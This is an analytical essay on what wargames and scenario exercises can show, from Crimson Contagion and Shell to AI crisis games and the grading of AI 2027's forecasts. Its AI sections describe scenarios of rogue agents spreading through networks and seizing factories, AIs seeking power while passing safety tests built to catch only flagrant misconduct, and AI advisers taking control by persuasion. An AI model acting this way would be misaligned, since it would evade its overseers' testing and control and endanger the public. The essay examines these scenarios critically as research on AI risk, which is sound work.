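From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US health department (HHS) ran an exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carry a new strain of flu out of China. The exercise began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when 110 million Americans were forecast to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

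Covid-19 reached the United States a few months later. By December 2022, the country had recorded nearly 100 million cases and 1.1 million deaths, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Forging a Post-Pandemic Policy Agenda*. The similarity in case numbers is mostly a coincidence, because the exercise's designers chose how severe their flu would be, and the real total counts only confirmed infections over almost three years.

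The participants' findings about the government are more useful. They found that the country couldn't make enough masks, that agencies didn't know who was responsible for what, and that HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous new flu strain appeared. All three problems occurred in 2020. Congress approved its first emergency funding, of $8.3 billion, in March, more than six weeks after the first confirmed American case.

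One HHS finding was wrong, or at least too pessimistic. HHS concluded that money from the government's main disaster fund was "likely not available" because the law didn't define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. In March 2020, the president used the same law to declare an emergency, and he later approved major disaster declarations for every state. Participants had correctly noticed that the law was unclear, but they couldn't know how a president under pressure would interpret it.

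The government had little time to act on the findings, since HHS's covering message is from December 2019 and the report itself is from January 2020. But officials had known about some of the problems for much longer. According to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, the planning took place "many layers down in the bureaucracy" and never got enough attention from Congress or the top of the administration. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the administration did little about many of the lessons.

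### Scenarios written for oil companies and climate scientists

In the best-known success of scenario planning, Pierre Wack's team warned Shell's managers of a sharp rise in oil prices. In autumn 1973, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Consultants often say that Shell did better than its rivals because of the warning.

Wack was more modest, writing later that the scenarios had interested managers but that much of the company didn't change its behaviour until the crisis came. He did credit them with helping Shell to cut back on new refineries sooner than its competitors. Around the same time, Shell bought into a nuclear reactor business and lost heavily on it. An executive who correctly expected expensive oil could easily have thought nuclear power a good investment, so a good forecast may have encouraged a bad decision. It is hard to judge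 how much the scenarios helped, because we can't observe how Shell would have done without them, and only a handful of companies were of similar size.

Long-run emissions scenarios are easier to check because they contain numbers. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, without saying how likely any of them was. Across the scenarios, carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 range from below their 1990 level to several times that level. Actual emissions have stayed within the scenarios' range, but the range was so wide that they were unlikely to fall outside it.

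Whether researchers criticized emissions scenarios as too low or too high has depended on when they checked. In 2007, Michael Raupach and colleagues reported that fossil fuel emissions had grown by more than 3% a year since 2000, faster than in even the IPCC's most fossil-intensive scenario. In the 2010s, growth slowed to about 1% a year. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that researchers should stop treating a newer high-emissions scenario as "business as usual", partly because it required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100.

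Emissions may also fall below those in a frightening scenario partly because governments acted on it. The 40 scenarios deliberately left out new climate policies, so a gap between them and real emissions isn't enough to show that their assumptions about the economy or technology were wrong.

### Why these cases can't give an accuracy rate

People remember the wargames above largely because something similar happened later, and they rarely write retrospectives about games depicting wars that never happened. The share of successes among these cases is therefore not a meaningful measure of how often wargames anticipate events.

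Suppose researchers had complete records of 200 games in which players tested a plan and predicted whether it would fail. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| | Informative games | Worthless games |
|---|---|---|
| Hits: players predicted failure and the plan failed | 15 | 15 |
| Misses: players predicted success and the plan failed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms: players predicted failure and the plan worked | 45 | 105 |
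| Correct reassurance: players predicted success and the plan worked | 130 | 70 |
| Share of plans that failed after a prediction of failure | 25% | 12.5% |
| Share of plans that failed after a prediction of success | 7% | 12.5% |

In the first set, a plan is more than three times as likely to fail if the players predicted failure, while in the second their prediction makes no difference. Yet both sets contain the same 15 hits, so a historian who knew only the famous stories couldn't tell them apart. The sets differ in their false alarms and correct reassurances, which hardly anyone writes about.

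Even with complete records, some games would be hard to classify. If commanders abandon a plan because it failed in a game, nobody finds out whether it would have failed in reality. Other games are about events that haven't happened, like the fictional war in Millennium Challenge 2002. RAND spent years gaming a Russian attack on the Baltic states, in which Russian forces often did well. After Russia performed poorly in Ukraine, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues reviewed those games in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023). The Russian army was less well trained and equipped than they had expected, and had supply problems from very early on. But RAND had assumed in the games that Russia would prepare more seriously for a war against NATO, so the war in Ukraine can't show whether the games' results were wrong. Gentile and colleagues advise wargamers to explain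 their assumptions clearly, so that others can learn the right lessons.

The record would also have to include the players' reasons. Otherwise, nine simulated hits by high-altitude bombers would count as a successful prediction of Midway.

Institutions don't keep records comparing past games with later events. When the GAO reviewed the Pentagon's wargaming in 2023, it found barriers to getting information about earlier games and a lack of standard qualifications for wargamers in the military services. Part of the problem is that many games are classified. But even with a complete archive of reports, nobody could calculate an accuracy rate unless the players had made definite predictions and someone had checked them. The health department has a similar gap. The GAO asked it to create a single programme for learning from exercises and emergencies across all its agencies. By January 2026, the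 department had written the procedures but had no completed report to show that they worked.

### If games aren't predictions

Many wargamers would say that scoring games against later events misunderstands their purpose. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies the SIGMA games and thinks they should have mattered more, told an audience at the Hoover Institution that people shouldn't judge a game by whether it predicted the future. She thinks games help people understand uncertainty and the reasoning behind decisions.

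This is a fair defence of a game used only to study how officials think. It is weaker when organisers also advertise their correct predictions, as the Hoover Institution did when it called the SIGMA games "chillingly accurate". It also doesn't cover games used to choose a policy. When Ball argued against bombing North Vietnam because of a game, he was relying on a prediction that the North would keep fighting if the US bombed it, and a conditional prediction like that can still be wrong.

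Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run crisis games for the US government in the early 1960s, gave a better argument for games. He pointed out that no one, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent can do one of those things. A government could spend months listing ways China might steal a model's weights and still miss one that a player in Beijing's role tries within minutes, such as bribing a cleaning contractor. The player's move can be useful for this purpose even if it isn't what China would most probably do.

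Schelling is right about the limits of working alone, but his argument doesn't show that a game will produce the surprises that matter, because all the players may overlook the same possibility. Hundreds of games at the Naval War College never included a kamikaze attack, presumably because no American officer playing Japan would have thought of ordering one. A game can also produce silly surprises, and planners who prepare for those waste money.

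Organisers could test Schelling's claim without waiting for a war. Before the game, each participant would privately list everything they think could happen. A second group would discuss the problem for the same amount of time without playing. Outside experts who don't know where each idea came from would then judge which of the new possibilities are plausible and important. If the discussion group came up with just as many good new possibilities, the game wasn't worth the extra cost. This comparison would have been useful in 1964, when Robert Johnson's group reached SIGMA's main conclusion without a game.

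Some findings can be checked against facts that exist at the time, even if the event in the scenario never happens. In 2019, anyone who doubted that the US would run short of masks could have compared the number its factories made with the number its hospitals would need. A lawyer could have told HHS that a president might well interpret the disaster law broadly.

To test whether a game improved decisions, organisers can write down the plan before the game and again a few months later. Outsiders can then judge any changes by what people knew at the time, not by how events turned out. Crimson Contagion would do badly on this test because its participants identified a real shortage of masks, but the country was still short of them when the pandemic arrived.

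## What exercises about advanced AI have shown

Most of the crises in exercises about advanced AI haven't happened, so nobody can check the exercises against events, as historians have done with the Vietnam games. Readers can still ask whether each result came from the designers or the players. Before play starts, the designers decide things like how fast AI improves, what goals it has and what goes wrong, and the players decide the rest. If the designers write that AI agents escape, the escape is an assumption, even if 50 groups play through it. Only the players' decisions can count as findings, and a real president might still decide differently.

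### Intelligence Rising

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began Intelligence Rising in 2017 as an unstructured role-play and later gave it rules. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a diagram of which advances lead to which. Teams commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's and may keep some secret. The facilitator works out the results using dice, each team's scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power, and a good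 deal of judgement. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe, and so whether humanity survives.

The three lead facilitators listed recurring patterns from their combined notes and memories. For most patterns, they also named the rule or game feature involved, so readers can separate what the designers contributed from what the players did.

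| Recurring pattern | What the designers built in | What the players did |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early | Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared |
| Games end badly when several teams deploy | Each team's AI gets its own safety roll, and one failure spoils the ending | Teams often reached the top of the tree on the same final turn |
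| Agreements to slow down break | The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or cheat | In the few games with such an agreement, at least one party usually cheated |
| Teams steal AI secrets | Teams have cyber power to spend, and research can be secret | Players used it widely for spying, especially as governments |
| Nobody waits at the end | Teams have victory conditions, and the facilitator offers the choice to delay | No team delayed deployment over safety |

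The second row is partly arithmetic. Suppose each team's AI has a 70% chance of being safe, and the game ends well only if every deployed AI is safe. The chance of a good ending is then 70% if one team deploys, 49% (0.7²) if two do, and about 34% (0.7³) if three do. This rule may well be right, but playing more games can't test it because the designers wrote it into the game, so the argument for it has to come from elsewhere.

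A game's rules can produce what is later reported as a finding. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) listed the race between technology companies among the developers' findings, although they had designed the game so that companies would race unless governments stepped in. Part of the pattern did come from the players. Those running companies told governments that safety mattered and then often neglected it in their own research, which no rule required.

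In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever did (last row), even though many players already knew about those concerns. If about 40 teams had the choice, the true rate of delay among players like these is probably below about 7%.

However, teams often faced this choice on the final turn. A team that waited would have had no later turn to benefit from it, and a rival might have deployed anyway. Real executives, by contrast, would still have a company to run afterward. Some groups did pause earlier, before anyone had built such an AI, and the facilitators say this often prevented a catastrophe. That benefit comes partly from the rules, since more safety research improves a team's chances at the end, but the players themselves chose to pause. They may have found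 it easier to wait when turns remained.

Other patterns probably reflect the players more than the governments they played. Players cast as China usually took safety seriously, and games tended to end badly after a Republican president replaced a Democrat. But eight games were held online, and all but one of the rest took place in Europe or the United States. The facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The facilitators also say they became more accepting of China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western countries. However, they had mostly watched Westerners play a careful Chinese government, which is weak evidence of how the real one would act.

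The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, so that players would leave thinking progress might be faster than they had expected. By 2024, the game's pace had proved more accurate than those estimates. That accuracy was luck on the designers' part and did not come from the players.

### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's Infinite Potential series, 10 to 16 people usually spend two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a response. They then do the same for a second stage of the crisis, which is usually worse. Rich Girven, who works on the series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness" and says RAND ran 52 of these exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios.

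*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the players act as advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The designers wrote both turns in advance, so the agents are responsible even if the players spent the first turn preparing to fight China.

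The players mainly concluded that the government must be able to find out quickly who is behind such an attack. They wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait if China was responsible, but to seek China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was. The United States could hardly do both at once. The designers had withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players how to handle the uncertainty, so the players were bound to discuss identifying the attacker. The conflict between the two responses is more informative because the players worked it out themselves. It also led them to look for measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

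All four groups in RAND's exercises wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue agents and thought it would help to set up a back channel beforehand. But nobody played China, so they never found out whether a Chinese official would have believed them. Nobody judged whether their counterattacks, which ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, would have worked. RAND's exercises can therefore record a bad idea without testing it, whereas players in Intelligence Rising can see their bad ideas fail during the game.

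In every scenario, RAND looks for the issues players struggled with, the capabilities they wished they had and the plans they lacked. The notetakers also record needs that the discussion only implied. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues list seven issues, seven capabilities and five plans, but don't estimate what any of them would cost. Exercises run this way will nearly always lead to the conclusion that the government needs more capabilities or plans.

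The recommendations an exercise produces also depend on who is invited. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's progress. Those who worried more about safety recommended steps that might give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China. All the players faced the same crisis, so much of the difference probably came from beliefs they already held.

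In another scenario, Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of it with 119 people, whose top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That is a predictable response to a pandemic, but early warning would also help against natural pandemics, so it might be worth buying even if AI never produces a dangerous virus.

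RAND's largest set of results is about the economy. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) brings together 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could quickly displace entire categories of workers and might overwhelm existing safety nets. Severe economic disruption was the premise of every game, so the games can show that people with varied backgrounds think the safety net couldn't cope with such a shock, but not that the shock is likely, however many are played. Employment figures would be better evidence of how likely it is.

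### Cabinet exercises in three European countries

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly backed and funded, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with the same capabilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so the cabinet could no longer solve the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

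These players were much more like the people who would handle a real crisis than were the students and trainees who played many of the Intelligence Rising games. The players in all three countries raised largely the same issues, though they had all worked through the same script.

Some of the officials' requests followed directly from that script. The designers gave the cabinet no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks itself, so the officials asked for independent experts who could. Other results depended more on how the officials behaved. They spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold for a crisis beforehand. This finding is useful because each government could quickly check whether it has such a threshold. The officials also had to decide whether to act against a company their own government had promoted,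 which would mean admitting a mistake. A planner working alone might have treated that as a purely technical decision.

Players in Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots also wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models or check companies' claims about them. The designers had made technical facts hard to get in all these scenarios, so the agreement among players is weaker evidence than it seems. A minister could test the conclusion without a game by asking how many people in the government can evaluate a leading AI model within a week.

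### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project gives its players much more freedom. About 25 exercises informed *AI 2027*, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Readers can learn very little from that number alone. They would learn more from knowing in how many games the leading company kept using an AI that its safety team distrusted, and what the players who shut the AI down had been told.

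The project's designers choose the starting point and much of the pace. In a later version, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, play begins in January 2028. A leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and writes code as well as the company's best engineers, and the organisers tell players in advance that progress accelerates from there. Players take roles such as the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team and China. They decide how to respond to the acceleration, which the designers have assumed will happen.

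A participant in two of the project's games reported that the humans easily won the first and the AIs easily won the second. In the first game, the organisers cast the US government as much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than they really expected it to be. The US led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. In the second, the organisers made China the cautious and competent government instead. China wanted to avoid both an AI takeover and American dominance, while the other players acted as they thought their real counterparts would.

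These results show that the project's games don't always end in an AI takeover, but not that American caution matters more than Chinese caution. Each kind of game was played only once, and luck could easily have changed either result. The games also differed in more than which country was cautious. In the second, for example, the person playing the AIs drew the AIs' goals from a range that included good and bad ones, and a different draw might have changed the ending. To separate these causes, the organisers would have to play each version many times with the AIs' goals matched, as in the experimental wargames.

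The organisers had also decided before the first game that the American president would want a pause. The games could therefore test whether other countries would accept one, but not whether a real president would propose it. The claim "Humans win if the US is cautious and competent" thus partly describes the set-up.

The participant's explanation is more useful than the score. The US has more computing power than China, so if talks fail it can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of a takeover. China has no such alternative and will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that isn't worried about a takeover. Analysts can examine each step of this argument without playing again, for instance by estimating how large America's lead in computing power is and how quickly China could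 close it.

One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), so China had little time to build support or catch up. The designers chose this start date, and a cautious China might have done better in a game that began three years earlier.

The second game also produced a more specific warning about safety testing. The AIs wanted power but respected some ethical limits. The American companies' tests missed the AIs' desire for power because they checked mainly for flagrant misconduct, which these AIs would have avoided anyway. The participant didn't know of any good tests for power-seeking or for dangerous powers of persuasion. Safety researchers can investigate that gap whether or not real AIs resemble the ones in the game. The participant was less sure about another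 part of the story, in which AI advisers gained control by persuading the people they advised, because real AIs may not be that persuasive.

### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies run their own exercises, with players who would hold the same jobs in a real crisis. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water.

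The planners also assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down after a disaster. They thought the Democrats would then run into trouble because many in Congress don't understand the technology, the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and people can already download many powerful models.

OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi describes the planners' assumptions but not the rules or the players' decisions, so outsiders can't learn from these exercises how executives would behave in a crisis. The work includes red-teaming of worst cases, but Curi reports that it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. It is sensible for a company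 to rehearse this, but the public would probably be more interested in whether the company could stop its own agents from spreading.

Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Anyone will be able to check that forecast by October 2027 if someone first defines "major event."

### Effects on players and decisions

People who agree to spend an afternoon on an AI crisis game probably take the subject seriously already. Players came to Intelligence Rising largely by word of mouth. In at least 25 of its 43 games, more than half of the players worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. RAND first invited officials whose agencies dealt with AI or national security, then added people that invitees and its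 own experts recommended. Even so, 33 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, and only 17 were current or former officials.

Expert participants improve the technical discussion, but if nearly all of them arrive believing that AI could escape human control, their agreement that governments should prepare for it isn't independent evidence of the danger. None of the series has reported a controlled comparison with a group of sceptics, or with a group that read the same briefing and talked for two hours without roles.

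The organisers can share a view too. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions, compared notes between games and wrote up the results. They filled in forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. A facilitator who expects treaties to fail may rule against them more often and remember their failures better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and would like other teams to run similar games and compare the results. RAND's early exercises relied partly on gifts from donors who also support work on AI risk, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

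The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe that playing can greatly change people's minds, for example by making very rapid change seem possible or showing how much depends on cybersecurity. This impression comes from talking to players during and just after the games, and they said a separate study using surveys and interviews would follow. RAND's facilitators ask players at the end of the second turn to look back at their first response. This may help players notice a mistake, but it doesn't measure whether they think or act differently a month later. A change of mind also isn't necessarily an improvement. When Tetlock's experts imagined more futures, their forecasts got worse.

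There is also little public evidence that any of these exercises has changed a government's decision, though officials may have later set a crisis threshold or opened a channel to Beijing without disclosing it. The clearest influence so far is on written scenarios, since the AI Futures Project's games helped shape *AI 2027*.

Smith and colleagues have suggested that they may run Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly analyse the cyberattack and trace it to its source. This would test their recommendations better. If those players still can't agree on a response, faster attribution is probably worth less than the first four groups thought, and the government might do better to spend the money on backup systems for power and water.

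## Scoring published AI scenarios against what happened

Exercises about advanced AI rarely produce dated predictions, but some written scenarios do. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published 20 months ago, gives dates and numbers throughout. By most measures, AI has advanced somewhat more slowly than in the story, though it may be ahead on the measure that matters most. Little has happened so far that tests the story's claims about dangerous AI.

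### Turning a story into a number

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded the first part of their own scenario. They picked out the claims definite enough to check, such as a benchmark score by a certain month, and looked up what had happened. For each claim, they estimated a *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 0.5 means progress was half as fast. They then averaged the multipliers and used the result to adjust the dates in the rest of the scenario.

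For a dated event, the multiplier is the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. When the team published *AI 2027* at the start of April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI took until October. Counting to the middle of June and the beginning of October gives

2.5 months / 6 months ≈ 0.42

The team's own figure for valuation was 44%. But the scenario gives only a month, and counting to the first or last day of June would change the figure to 33% or 50%. Small differences in dates have a large effect on the multipliers for events early in the scenario. If the team had predicted the same event two years ahead and it had come four months late, the multiplier would have been 24/28, or 86%.

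A short delay can also sound better than it is. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found progress "roughly one month behind", with the predictions for August 2025 essentially met by the end of September. Counting from April, five months of predicted progress took six months, a pace of 83%. At that pace, an event due in January 2027 would come about four months late.

If a predicted event hasn't happened yet, graders can compare amounts instead of dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the predicted 13. The best score was still only 81% at the end of the year, so the outside assessment was too generous on this item.

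To adjust the later dates, the team stretches the time since April 2025, which it writes as 2025.25. The scenario has AI taking over coding at about the start of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen at

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.65 ≈ 2027.9

or late 2027. Superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they also gave a later range, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

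### Fifteen grades and several averages

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress on the numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then combined the categories. Depending on the kind of average, the result was between 58% and 66%. Combining the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

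The difference matters for the dates. The table applies the team's formula to each result.

| Method | Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| By category, highest result | 66% | November 2027 | June 2029 |
| By prediction, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| By prediction, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

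The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. An example with invented scores gives the same two averages. If the seven computing predictions each score 0.95, and the other eight average 0.575 and are spread evenly over four categories, the mean of all 15 predictions is (7 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.575)/15 = 0.75. The mean of the five category averages is (0.95 + 4 × 0.575)/5 = 0.65.

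The AI Futures Project preferred scoring by category because its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and it can track capabilities directly. That is a good reason not to let computing power make up almost half the score, but it doesn't determine how many categories there should be or whether they should count equally. The 65% figure therefore also depends on an arbitrary assumption, though the team made this easy to see by publishing the other results.

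A single category can also have a large effect on the mean score. The AI Futures Project gave a score of only 17% to *uplift*, the extent to which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. If there were five equal categories with a mean of 65%, dropping uplift would raise the mean to 77%. The score was low largely because the team revised its estimate of the starting point. After the team published the scenario, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The team then decided that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than it had thought. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so the score was very low even though uplift had clearly grown during the year.

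The team's prediction for another item was unclear. METR also measures *time horizons*, the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Progress on coding tasks at 80% reliability was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in an erroneous graph the team had shared. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so a strict grader would probably use 0.66.

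### The changing verdict in 2026

The team came to view the scenario more favourably over the year, and its forecasts moved closer. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| 2026 | Progress compared with *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder | Lifland's median date |
|---|---|---|---|
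| February | About 65% of the pace | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Not graded again | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| July | About 75%, on a preliminary analysis | No new forecast | No new forecast |
| August | 70–90% | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The grading only slightly influenced these forecasts. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) mainly cited faster progress in coding agents. In August, the grading moved Kokotajlo's forecast by one month.

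The higher figure for August also reflects a change in method. The AI Futures Project removed its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions because they were old, and began estimating uplift separately for public models and models used inside companies. Removing a slow item like the SWE-bench score raises the average even if actual progress hasn't changed. The team may have had good reasons for each change, but the rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't measure faster progress alone.

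But some of the improvement was real. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times 12) was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026, Anthropic's was around $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario. Valuations, which had scored 44% in February, were roughly on schedule within a few months.

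The political predictions for mid-2026 did worse. In a part of the story called "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a top priority. The project thought it would probably have heard if this had happened. It rated the claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind as "basically right". The measured gap is seven months in one version of the August post and four in another, and the claim was loose enough for the project to grade it as right in both.

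In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) clarified that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with nothing such as a government slowdown holding it back. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to refute, since anyone could blame a slowdown if AI progress fell behind them.

### METR's estimate and the November update

From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data and surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

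Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later. The related uplift item had been the scenario's worst in February, so the verdict on the scenario's central mechanism had reversed in nine months.

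The estimate is very uncertain. METR's figure for the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The same simple calculation turns 1.1 and 2.9 into AI-driven speed-ups of about 1.08 and 2.3. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be weak evidence about messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the analysis.

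If the estimate is right, the scenario did better than the model its creators later built to improve on it. In their last forecasts, made less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The miss concerned the process that drives all the model's later dates, although 4% events do sometimes happen. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the model was wrong and looked for the reason, but reached no firm conclusion.

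They now all think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Roughly, such an AI would let a company replace even the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

One of their methods kept only the model's runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This method is weak after such a surprise, because the remaining runs come from the unlikely end of a model that has just failed and may match the estimate for the wrong reasons. When the team also required a match to a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They don't depend on the failed model in the same way, but some rely on employees' reports of how much AI helps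 them.

Other readers of the METR report drew different conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the report with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as before and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" it.

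### How other forecasters did

The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
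| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

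The benchmark forecasts were good, but the median revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, partly because the starting figure was months out of date. A better starting figure would have been $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, the top of the growth range many forecasters used, would have given only $19.2 billion.

The group also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Its median estimates were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for weapons such as biological ones, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These estimates have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much about the group's accuracy.

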